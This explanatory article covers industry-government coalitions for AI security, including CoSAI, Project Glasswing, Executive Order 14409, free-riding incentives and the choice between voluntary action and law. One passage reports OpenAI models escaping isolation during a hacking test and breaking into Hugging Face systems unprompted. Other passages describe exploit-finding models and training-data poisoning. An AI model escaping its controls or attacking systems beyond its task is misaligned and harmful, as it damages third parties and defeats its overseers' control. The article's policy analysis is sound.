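# Industry-government coalitions in AI security governance

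## What industry-government coalitions for AI security are

An industry-government coalition for AI security is a standing arrangement in which companies and public agencies pool information, tools or money for a shared security aim while each member stays independent. Most are voluntary, and they exist because companies and governments control different means of protection. A few companies build the frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. Private firms also run most of the critical infrastructure, meaning the power, water, banking, hospital and communications systems whose failure would endanger the public. Governments have intelligence services, the power to compel and prosecute, and the duty to answer to the public when an essential service stops.

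Industry and government each have information the other needs. A power company is likely to see the first signs of an intrusion into its own network. The government-technology outlet MeriTalk reported that a 2024 White House memorandum described private operators as "often our first line of defense" and directed the intelligence agencies to share information with them. An AI developer knows what its unreleased model can do, and outsiders cannot test that model unless the developer cooperates or a law forces it to. Intelligence agencies know something about who is trying to misuse such models, but Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, expects that knowledge to remain too highly classified for developers to use.

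### The terms

Much joint activity falls short of a coalition. In August 2026 nearly 130 organisations signed an open letter, led by OpenAI, calling for a worldwide surge in cyber defence, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*. Signing such a letter does not by itself create a body that pools anything. Neither does an ordinary supply contract, because the agency only buys what the company sells.

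Bodies whose members are all companies are borderline cases, but they do part of the same work, and public agencies often deal with them directly. In spring 2026, for example, the main writers of AI security guidance began meeting as MOSAIC to make their advice consistent. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, the founding participants include the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body.

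AI security means protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse, and protecting everyone else from attacks made with AI or by AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Tampering shows why firms struggle to manage the problem alone. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites 2025 research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden weakness in models of very different sizes. An attacker could post such documents publicly and reach many later models without breaking into a developer's systems.

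AI safety is a neighbouring field that focuses on whether a model's own behaviour matches human values and intentions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces an apparent shift in US federal policy from safety towards security. Events described in the same briefing illustrate why coalitions need resilient governance, meaning governance that keeps working when threats change, a member leaves or a government changes course. President Biden signed a broad AI order in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Some similar tasks returned in June 2026, in Trump's Executive Order 14409. A partnership that depended entirely on the first order would have lost its basis for almost a year and a half.

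The phrase "techno-economic coalition" has no settled definition. Here, "techno-economic" describes only what the members contribute: models, computing power, code, money and access to markets, often in place of legal authority. A coalition mostly has to offer a company something to get it to act, rather than order it to as a regulator can. Governments do not always contribute generously. The Congressional Research Service noted in July 2026 that the Treasury, which was to lead a new AI clearinghouse under the June order, had not specifically requested funding for it for 2027.

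Governments still have legal authority over the companies that cooperate with them. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order based on voluntary collaboration, the US government forced Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to withdraw two of its most capable systems. Anthropic disputed the grounds and restored access on 30 June after an agreement. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game", in which both sides made up the rules as they went.

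### The four jobs

Coalitions in this field do four jobs, and many concentrate on one or two of them.

- They share warnings. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, worked with companies on a playbook for voluntarily reporting incidents and weaknesses in AI systems.
- They find and fix flaws. Members of Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June 2026, run a shared response team for vulnerabilities in critical open-source software.
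- They test and protect models. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can choose to let the US government examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
- They write common practices. Members of the Coalition for Secure AI draft standards for securing the chain of software components that goes into an AI system.

These jobs call for different kinds of membership. A warning about an attack under way helps anyone who runs the same equipment, so a body that circulates warnings benefits from having many members. Attackers could misuse details of an unpatched flaw or an unreleased model, so sharing either favours small, carefully vetted groups. Common practices are harder to establish when several organisations publish competing guidance. The SANS Institute's chief AI officer complained that students who asked which AI security framework to follow got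 different answers from different respected sources.

### From the first ISACs to 2024

Bodies that share warnings are the oldest kind of coalition. In May 1998 President Clinton signed a White House directive, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1998), reasoning that automation had linked once-separate infrastructures and opened new ways to attack them. He treated protection as a responsibility that owners, operators and government shared. Market incentives were to be the first choice, with regulation only where the market had materially failed, and he preferred that companies take part voluntarily. The directive also required defences to be "robustly adaptive" because technology and threats would keep changing.

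Clinton told officials to encourage industry to create a private centre for sharing and analysing threat information. The government then asked each infrastructure sector to set up its own Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*, and the first formed in 1999. An ISAC is a membership organisation, typically a nonprofit, through which one sector shares warnings about threats. Most now take incident reports around the clock. The council also says many ISACs pass on usable information faster than government does, though it gives no figures.

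In January 2001, more than two and a half years after the directive, Nextgov's *IT firms join to share security information* (2001) listed centres in only four of the eight sectors: banking and finance, telecommunications, electric power, and information technology, where nineteen companies had just formed one. Members of Congress were already working on legislation to make companies more comfortable sharing sensitive information with each other and with the government, which suggests that voluntary sharing needed some legal help almost from the start.

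In August 2021, CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which agencies and companies plan their defences together before an incident as well as exchanging warnings (CISA, 2021). A coalition specific to AI followed on 18 July 2024. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) described it as an industry forum that would draw on Google's existing security framework. Adkins, a Google security executive, told an audience that "it's not a regulation" (Axios, *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards*). The same year, a Hoover Institution proposal called for a "historic public-private partnership" on AI and national security. The idea of such partnerships was therefore circulating well before the events of 2026 made it urgent.

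### Claude Mythos Preview and the rush of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple test procedure. The researchers put the model in an isolated computing environment with a program and its source code, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail, and ran the program to check. It then either reported no flaw or described the flaw and provided a working demonstration. A fresh copy of the model reviewed the report to filter out trivial findings.

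The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. One was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found it in a batch of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total.

An attacker who finds a flaw also needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a program do something it should not. The jump in exploit writing was larger. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues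 (2026) later wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that their greatest concern was the model's ability to combine such pieces into a complete attack.

Epoch AI, an outside research group, also judged Mythos Preview a major step forward in exploit development, based on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute drew no conclusion about well-defended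 systems. The results are more relevant to the many organisations that are small and weakly defended.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for any of this. The skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Anthropic restricted the model because a general release would have given it to attackers on the same day as maintainers, the often unpaid people responsible for open-source software, who still had to write the fixes. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the researchers had found. Anthropic instead gave selected defenders a head start through Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the partners, along with roughly 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software.

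The head start raised problems that Anthropic could not settle alone. It was short. When Anthropic expanded the project, it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had also chosen who would benefit, and the best-known participants were large firms with their own security teams. And if many well-equipped teams scan the same code, they will repeatedly report the same flaws to maintainers who were already behind.

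Several provisions of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), closely match these problems. Trump directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Where appropriate, those tools could include "covered frontier models", the order's term for models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold in a classified test. Trump also gave agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse, a central office that receives reports of flaws, removes duplicates, ranks them and passes them to whoever can act on them. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle.

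The order does not mention Mythos, so the link between them depends on other evidence. Hersman says the model's abilities prompted new directives and structures. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic was discussing those abilities with US officials when it announced the model, even though it was in two legal disputes with the government at the time. The timing also suggests a link, and the restricted release seems to have been the trigger, though not the only cause.

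Companies and states organised as well. Akrites began on 25 June with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft taking part. The Open Secure AI Alliance followed in July, and its members build and share open security tools, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. Microsoft joined it too, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*. In August, California announced its own cyber defence programme, one of several state and private efforts covered in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Companies that want to take part now have to choose among overlapping bodies.

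Most of these new bodies deal with software flaws, a narrower field than AI security. Hersman doubts that arrangements built for cyber threats will carry over to other kinds of misuse. In biology, for instance, companies and governments had no established channel for sharing information about threats.

### The main types

Members join these arrangements voluntarily, but membership can carry obligations. Executive Order 14409 rules out reading its model-access provisions as a licensing scheme, yet any early access the government receives comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The Wiley Rein lawyers advise companies to check any programme's terms and legal obligations before joining.

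| Type | Who leads | Who belongs | What members exchange | Is anything binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector centre (ISACs) | Infrastructure owners and operators | Organisations in one sector | Threat warnings, incident reports, advice | No general duty to join under the 1998 directive |
| Government-led defence body (Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative) | CISA | Federal, state and local agencies; technology and telecoms firms | Joint plans, incident information | No; companies share AI incident information voluntarily |
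| Government clearinghouse (Gold Eagle) | Treasury, CISA and the Department of War | AI developers, infrastructure operators, open-source partners | Reports of flaws, priorities, patches | Entry is voluntary; contract terms may apply inside |
| Early-access framework (Executive Order 14409) | US security and economic agencies | Developers that opt in | Models before release, test results | Entry is voluntary; confidentiality rules cover the government's access |
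| Developer's access programme (Project Glasswing) | The AI developer | Partners the developer selects | Use of a restricted model, lessons learned | No legal duty to join; the developer controls access |
| Industry body under a nonprofit host (Coalition for Secure AI, Akrites) | Member companies and the host | Mainly technology companies, with some banks | Standards and tools, or fixes for flaws | No legal duty to join |

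## Deciding when to rely on a coalition and when to legislate

Members of a coalition can usually refuse a task or leave, so a coalition is a weak answer to any threat that one unwilling company can create alone, though it suits many other threats. Anyone planning a response should compare a coalition with passing binding rules, having a government do the work itself, and leaving the matter to the market, on the theory that firms will protect themselves and their customers because it is profitable.

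### Choosing an instrument

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training and runs on, can run it without the developer's safeguards. In a coalition, developers would warn each other of break-in attempts and agree on defences. Binding rules would require all developers of powerful models to meet a security standard, and inspectors would check that they do. A government acting directly might send its intelligence services after the likely thieves. Market incentives might also be enough, since developers have good reason to guard weights that are expensive to produce, and large customers may ask for proof that they are secure.

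The choice between a coalition and legislation depends largely on who holds the information. When several firms and agencies each see part of an attack, a coalition gives them a place to combine what they know. If a single firm knows everything and would rather keep quiet, the law will probably have to require disclosure. Agencies that hold secrets they cannot share may have to act on them alone. Markets depend on informed buyers, and customers can rarely tell whether a model's weights are well guarded until somebody steals them.

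Coalition members can also change their practice as soon as they agree to, whereas a law that names a particular defence may be out of date before it takes effect. This is a stronger argument against detailed rules than against law in general, since lawmakers can set a duty to keep model weights safe and leave the method to a standard that experts revise.

A planner should also consider how much damage one defector can do. Voluntary action can survive a firm that withholds warnings much better than one that fails to secure its model weights. If one firm in ten stays silent, the other nine still have each other's warnings. But if nine developers secure their weights and a tenth with an equally capable model does not, thieves will go to the tenth.

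The last test is whether firms gain by complying. If they do, market incentives may be enough, or a coalition may only need to help them coordinate. If compliance costs a firm money and mostly benefits others, someone has to pay the firm or compel it to comply.

For model weights, these tests point in different directions. Many organisations see signs of break-ins and attackers change their methods quickly, which favours a coalition for warnings. But one careless developer can undo the others' work, and much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people who never dealt with its developer. Both facts favour a legal minimum for security. Some other cases are simpler, at least as a starting point:

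| Problem | Deciding feature | Instrument to try first |
|---|---|---|
| An attack spreading through one industry | Each firm sees a part, and the details change daily | Coalition |
| Release of a dangerous new model | One developer can cause the harm alone | Binding rules |
| Foreign spies targeting AI developers | Agencies hold the key facts and cannot publish them | Government work, with warnings to the targets |
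| A small water utility with no security staff | The utility cannot pay, and no seller profits from helping it | Government money or direct help |
| Weak security in a product that buyers can test | Buyers can reward the safer seller | Market |

### The free-riding problem

Firms may not contribute to a coalition even when it suits the threat. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that much of the benefit of a firm's security goes to its partners, its sector and everyone else online, but the firm pays the whole cost. This invites free riding, in which firms benefit from others' contributions without making their own.

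Suppose ten firms can each share their warnings about attacks. A firm that shares loses 3, in staff time, legal review and possible embarrassment, and its warnings are worth 1 to each of the ten firms, including itself. If *n* firms share and everyone can read the warnings, each sharer ends with *n* − 3 and each silent firm with *n*.

| Firms that share | Result for each sharer | Result for each silent firm |
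|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 7 | (none left) |

A firm that shares alone loses 2, but all ten firms gain 7 each if they all share. Yet a firm always does better by staying silent, whatever the others do, because it gives up 3 to share and gets back only 1 from its own contribution. When the other nine share, for example, the tenth gets 9 by staying silent and 7 by sharing. If every firm reasons this way, none of them shares and they all end at 0.

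The obvious remedy is to exclude firms that do not contribute. They then get 0, so free riding gains them nothing, and any firm that joins a group that already has at least three members comes out ahead. Reaching three is hard because one member alone loses 2, two members lose 1 each, and three only break even. Founders therefore do better to commit together than to start small and wait for others.

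Excluding a firm harms the members when its weakness puts them at risk. Attackers who break into an uninformed supplier, for instance, may use its connections to reach its customers. Suppose six firms contribute, and each uninformed outsider lowers every member's payoff by 1. If the six shut out the other four, each member ends with 6 − 3 − 4 = −1. If they share the warnings freely, those losses disappear and each member ends with 6 − 3 = 3.

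So the members lose 4 each if they carry out their threat to withhold warnings from outsiders. The outsiders can work this out too, so they have little reason to believe the threat. But if the members give in and share warnings freely, an outsider gets 6, twice as much as a member. A member that quits gets 5 instead of 3. The next member has the same reason to leave, and the coalition can shrink until nobody shares.

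With open warnings, contributing always leaves a firm exactly 2 worse off than staying silent, so any incentive worth more than 2 solves the problem. Lawmakers could fine silent firms more than that. A government could pay contributors more than 2, or pass legal protections that cut the cost of sharing from 3 to below 1. The coalition could also send its warnings to everyone and reserve for contributors some other benefit they value at more than 2, such as security tools or early use of a new model.

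Real firms cannot measure these costs and benefits so precisely, and they differ in size. A large cloud company that gained 4 from its own warnings would share them whatever the others did. That may be one reason big technology firms often start coalitions, and why a coalition can survive some free riding.

### The case for coalitions

Supporters of voluntary action rely heavily on the argument that it is faster than legislation. OpenAI's open letter of August 2026, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicted that attacks using AI would become far more widespread "in the coming months". Its signatories wanted defenders to use the same technology to fix old weaknesses first. Few legislatures could pass a law in that time, let alone enforce one.

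The signatories also argued that if organisations share tools, practical knowledge and tested fixes, the work of one can protect many others. They asked security companies to help operators of critical infrastructure install AI defences, and to measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether the fixes work. These are better measures than the number of members or meetings.

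Coalitions also have the advantage of reaching across borders. *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing* (Coker, 2026) reports that the letter had more than 100 signatories when it appeared on 27 August. About a week later, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* put the number above 150. OpenAI's list included Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish bank BBVA and the Japanese firm NTT DATA alongside the large American companies, and no single legislature governs all of them.

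But the letter commits its signatories to very little. They called on frontier AI companies to provide "significant funding", training and hands-on support, but named no amount, deadline or anyone to check, so a company could hardly break the promise. In the ten-firm example, signing would cost far less than 3, so a long list of names is weak evidence about how many firms will contribute. OpenAI followed up within days with a programme to get its tools to frontline defenders, which is better evidence, but only about one company. Part of the signatories' plan also needed governments, which they asked to pay for defence at essential services that lack the money and to "impose costs on attackers".

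In May 2026, three months before the open letter, US trade associations representing community banks, electrical manufacturers, healthcare companies and others made a case based more on consent. They asked the government to promote voluntary practices for developing, testing and deploying advanced AI, and offered technical expertise and knowledge of daily operations in return (Salivio, 2026, *US trade groups call for AI cyber risk coordination*). A company that helps write a practice is more likely to understand it, and perhaps to follow it when nobody is watching.

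The associations complained that overlapping duties to report cyber incidents were straining security teams. This is a real drawback of legislating one agency at a time, since the people who file the reports are often also responding to the attack. The associations' members would also bear the cost of new rules, so their preference for voluntary practices is unsurprising. Still, they wanted federal agencies to agree on timelines, definitions and formats for reports, and did not ask for mandatory reporting to be abolished.

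The Internet Security Alliance offers a fuller bargain, which Larry Clinton calls a "social contract". Boards would treat AI security as a risk to the whole business, and firms would test their systems and report AI incidents into a shared mechanism. In return, government would reward firms that meet the standard. Clinton suggests preference in public purchasing, tax incentives, protection from lawsuits and legal protection for sharing information about AI threats. He says an incentive must be "economically powerful enough to change behavior", which in the ten-firm example means it must be worth more than 2.

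Clinton would accept regulation only if agencies remove duplication and each rule passes a cost-benefit test, with rules that fail expiring automatically. That test seems reasonable for routine security but is harder to apply to rare disasters. Nobody can reliably estimate the benefit of preventing an attack that has never happened, so a strict test could eliminate the rules that matter most. The proposal would also reward firms for following practices from a handbook that the Alliance wrote with an association of company directors. Clinton notes that PwC, MIT and the World Economic Forum have assessed those practices and found them effective. Even so, an industry group would be helping to write the standards for its own industry, which invites regulatory capture.

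### The case for law

In Europe, some of what the open letter's signatories requested was about to become compulsory. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence*, noted that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would require 24-hour vulnerability reports from 11 September, fifteen days after the letter appeared. A firm covered by such a law cannot opt out just because its competitors have. However, legislation can be slow even after it has passed. Constantin also noted that three member states were two years late with an EU directive meant to coordinate governments and industry.

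OpenAI moved towards binding rules during 2026. In April, its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* set out a plan centred on wider access to defensive tools and coordination between government and industry. The company's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* added a blueprint for a national framework that would build on state safety laws and strengthen CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models.

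During an internal test of hacking ability in July, with some safeguards reduced, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California the following month to strengthen the state's AI safety law.

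By 21 October, OpenAI was asking for duties that extended well beyond AI developers. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says governments "should require" developers, services that host and run models, organisations that offer AI products, and users to secure the systems they control. The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for such a duty. One company ran the test and another suffered a break-in, so the company deciding how carefully to run the test did not bear all the risk. Both companies signed the August letter, but it does not oblige signatories to contain their models.

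Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2026), went further on 8 December, writing in *AI safety can't wait* that technology was moving faster than "our collective ability to keep the public safe". Giella (2026) quoted his argument that the technology sector had created "a system that no one within it controls" in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*. This resembles the free-riding problem, except that the shared benefit comes from restraint rather than warnings. A company that holds back a dangerous model loses sales while everyone shares the benefit, and a less careful rival can release something similar anyway.

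Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of models at "the true frontier" before their release. It also proposed requiring providers to find out who is buying very large amounts of computing power. Lastly, it called for graduated legal powers, prepared in advance, that would begin with demands for information and more testing and could end with restrictions on access to computing power. *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges* (Mills, 2026) reported that Smith wanted Congress to act in the first half of 2027 and to let the government delay or stop a release that it judges too dangerous.

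### Why large firms ask for both

Microsoft and OpenAI signed the open letter and then asked for binding rules. Anthropic, which also signed, welcomed Microsoft's proposals. Giella reported that Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, wrote of "a broad consensus building in favor of mandatory testing".

Law and coalitions are compatible if they serve different purposes. Microsoft proposes separating three activities that people often lump together as information sharing: compulsory reporting of serious incidents, joint work by companies and agencies to contain those incidents, and a protected channel for reporting flaws, near misses and early warning signs. This division makes sense because a company should not be free to hide an incident that endangers others, but it will say little about a near miss if a regulator might use the report to punish it.

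A firm can sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone. In the ten-firm example, every firm would stay silent without a law, but would vote for one that made all ten contribute, because each would get 7 instead of 0. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accused the company of double standards. If the charge is right, it is a reason to doubt that Microsoft would restrain itself voluntarily, but not a reason to reject the rules, and it arguably makes them more necessary.

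Self-interest is probably also part of the explanation. Endicott thought the proposals looked like "pulling up the ladder" on smaller rivals, who would find testing and paperwork harder to afford. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) made a similar point about OpenAI's requests in September, arguing that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind. A large developer already has staff for most of what OpenAI requested, which included independent assessment, incident reporting, written notice when a model gets around security controls, and behavioural tests that a model must pass before release.

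Mills reports that Microsoft would exempt smaller models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If so, the criticism that regulation would shut out smaller competitors is weaker. But the exemption could leave a gap in the law where voluntary action is also weakest. Developers cannot withdraw a model's weights once they have published them, so a single sufficiently capable open-weight model could undermine every other developer's precautions. Lawmakers would have to decide how capable a model can be and still qualify for the exemption.

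The companies also disagree about how much power to give the state. Giella found OpenAI more cautious than Anthropic about letting government block a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than Smith and proposed a compulsory waiting period before some releases, as well as outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to companies. Large firms' general support for regulation is therefore too vague to plan around, and anyone judging a bill should check which models it covers, who does the testing, and whether a failed test can stop a release.

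The alternative to a statute in 2026 was often informal pressure. Smith praised the Trump administration for insisting, without a formal rule, that AI developers delay products or test them further. This weakens the argument from consent. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so a company that "volunteers" a delay is not acting entirely freely. It may also have no published standard to meet or decision to appeal. Microsoft asked for mandatory testing "under the rule of law", which would limit officials as well as companies. For a firm worried about arbitrary treatment, a clear statute can be safer than an informal understanding with officials or a voluntary scheme such as the one for early access to new models.

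### How companies kept their 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public test of voluntary promises in AI. It examines what companies did about eight commitments they made to the White House. Fifteen companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights.

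The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. They gave a company a point only when its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, contained enough evidence that it had kept that part of the commitment. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

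The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest in this area, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic publicly mentioned a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

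The low score shows that outsiders could not verify the promise, but it does not show that eleven companies left their weights unguarded. The companies had promised to publish their work on only one of the eight commitments, and publishing too much detail about security can help attackers. Some of them also develop few models of their own. Secrecy does not fully explain the low score, however, because at least one company published evidence for each of the three indicators.

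The scores for information sharing are the most useful for anyone building a coalition. All sixteen companies belonged to an information-sharing forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven could show that they belonged to a forum that shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show an arrangement for giving the government non-public information, in their case direct access to their models for testing. This is roughly what the free-riding example predicts, because contributing to a body demands much more from a company than joining it.

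Self-interest explains some of the other results. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. But self-interest does not explain why companies averaged only 34% on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, since a company that offers such rewards has every reason to publicise them.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Supporters of coalitions can cite this gap, but the members were also mostly large developers, and all six had signed the commitments in the first round, so they may have been readier to comply from the start. Inflection, the only first-round signer outside the Forum, scored 37%. This is weak evidence that membership had some effect, since Inflection is only one company and much smaller than most of the members.

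Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the companies' promises changed their behavior, and they had no comparable group under binding rules. They noted that little evidence exists on whether voluntary or mandatory approaches to AI work better. The commitments did succeed in one respect, because they remained in place after Trump rescinded Biden's AI order. A voluntary promise can therefore outlast the government that obtained it, although nobody is then responsible for checking whether companies keep it.

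Later evidence is thinner and mixed. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six new safety incidents and pledged to reveal future ones within six to twelve days, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026). The newsletter called this a first for an AI developer. A specific deadline is a clear improvement on the 2023 wording because outsiders can tell when the company misses it, at least for incidents that become known. But OpenAI set the deadline itself and can change it, and no rule requires its competitors to match it. In December Smith said that voluntary disclosure was not enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). Microsoft was not among the worst performers on the 2023 commitments, with a score of 73%.

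Wang and colleagues suggest three changes that a coalition could write into its founding documents. Each commitment should be defined clearly enough to tell whether a company has kept it. It should apply only to companies whose business it fits, so that a firm without models does not promise to protect model weights. Members should also publish evidence that they are keeping their commitments, for example in a report six months after signing. The 2023 signatories said they intended to follow their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. A new coalition could go further and set a date by which members will ask for a law if too few have published evidence.

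## Choosing the host, the members and the voting rules

Outsiders can check commitments only if an organisation writes them down and collects the evidence. Its founders have to choose a legal home for it, called the host, and settle who may join, how members make decisions, who pays and who owns the results. They should choose the host first, because its rules often partly determine the other choices.

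### The host

A standards body can take in a new coalition as one of its projects. OASIS Open, an international consortium for open standards and software, houses the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) this way. Founders get ready-made rules on voting, patents and publication, which rivals may accept more easily because none of them wrote the rules. But OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022) require a project to hold its official discussions and keep its documents on publicly visible systems. Such systems are suitable for writing guidance but not for sharing details of an unpatched flaw.

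A new nonprofit can write its own rules and keep information confidential, but its founders must first find directors, staff and lawyers. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, operates through two linked nonprofits, each with its own governing board. A trade association already has an office, paying members and usually some experience with what competitors may legally discuss, but officials may treat its security advice as lobbying.

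A coalition hosted by a single company can move fastest. Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August 2026, about a week after its launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). But rivals may stay away from a competitor's project, and Muncaster's launch coverage, *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (2026), focused on the developers that had not joined. Nvidia's leadership may not have been why they stayed out, because the alliance promotes open models and they mainly sell closed ones. On its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, the alliance now describes itself as a Linux Foundation project. Moving to a neutral host is a sensible second step for any coalition that one company starts.

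A government agency can offer intelligence and some legal protection, and few companies ignore its invitation. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AT&T were among the firms that joined CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative at its launch, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. But a new administration can cut the budget or close the body.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on another kind of host, a self-regulatory body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Their model is FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the developers at first wanted federal oversight. By late September they planned to go ahead without it and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The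 Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body would then lack much of what makes FINRA work, because US law obliges most brokers to belong to FINRA and a federal agency supervises it. An AI developer could leave a body that had neither feature.

### Members, votes, money and ownership

Open membership brings in more expertise and makes a coalition's guidance easier for outsiders to accept. It suits work that the coalition will publish anyway. The usual sign that membership is too open is that many organisations have joined but few people do the work. Membership by invitation protects secrets and lets founders pick organisations that will contribute, but a small group may miss problems. For example, if all the members are large and well defended, they may never hear about the attacks that hit other organisations.

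Paid tiers fall between the two and bring in income, which lets a coalition hire staff who do not work for any one member. A firm that pays is also somewhat more likely to send people to meetings. But a coalition that relies on a few large fees will find it hard to offend the companies that pay them. A government grant can keep fees low for hospitals or small utilities, but it makes the coalition depend on a budget it does not control.

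The main argument for consensus is that members of a voluntary body are more likely to follow a decision they all accepted. However, one reluctant member can delay a document or weaken it until it requires nothing of anyone. Voting stops a single member from blocking a decision, but that member may ignore the result. Letting the largest sponsors decide keeps their funding, but everyone else may see the output as the sponsors' work. None of these methods is quick enough during an attack, so a coalition that handles emergencies should authorise a few people in advance to act for it.

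Ownership gets less attention than it deserves, partly because problems may take years to appear. A company could help write a standard, wait for others to build products on it, and then demand payment for a patent that the standard relies on. OASIS guards against this by having contributors promise not to enforce patents needed to use their part of an approved specification. Organisations on a project's governing board generally make the same promise for the whole specification. If a company leaves, its promise still covers nearly everything the board approved before it left. If a project closes, OASIS keeps its files open to the public.

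Open licences let competitors and outsiders use the work without paying for it. Founders usually want this for guidance, but for a list of working attacks on AI models they would want restricted access and a written rule on what a departing member must delete.

### The Coalition for Secure AI

Google spent about a year assembling CoSAI before the launch on 18 July 2024, according to Adkins and Venables. The other founders were Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, PayPal and Wiz. Many of them already had or were writing their own AI security standards, as Axios pointed out, so part of the task was to reconcile existing work.

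The charter of CoSAI (2024) sets a broad scope that covers model theft, poisoned training data and prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model malicious instructions. It excludes questions of content, such as misinformation and bias, and counts "malware generation" among them. By 2026, models that could write attack code were among the most urgent problems in the field. OASIS lets a project narrow its binding scope but not widen it, so CoSAI would probably need a new project to adopt a formal standard on stopping models from writing malware, though it can still advise defenders about AI-driven attacks.

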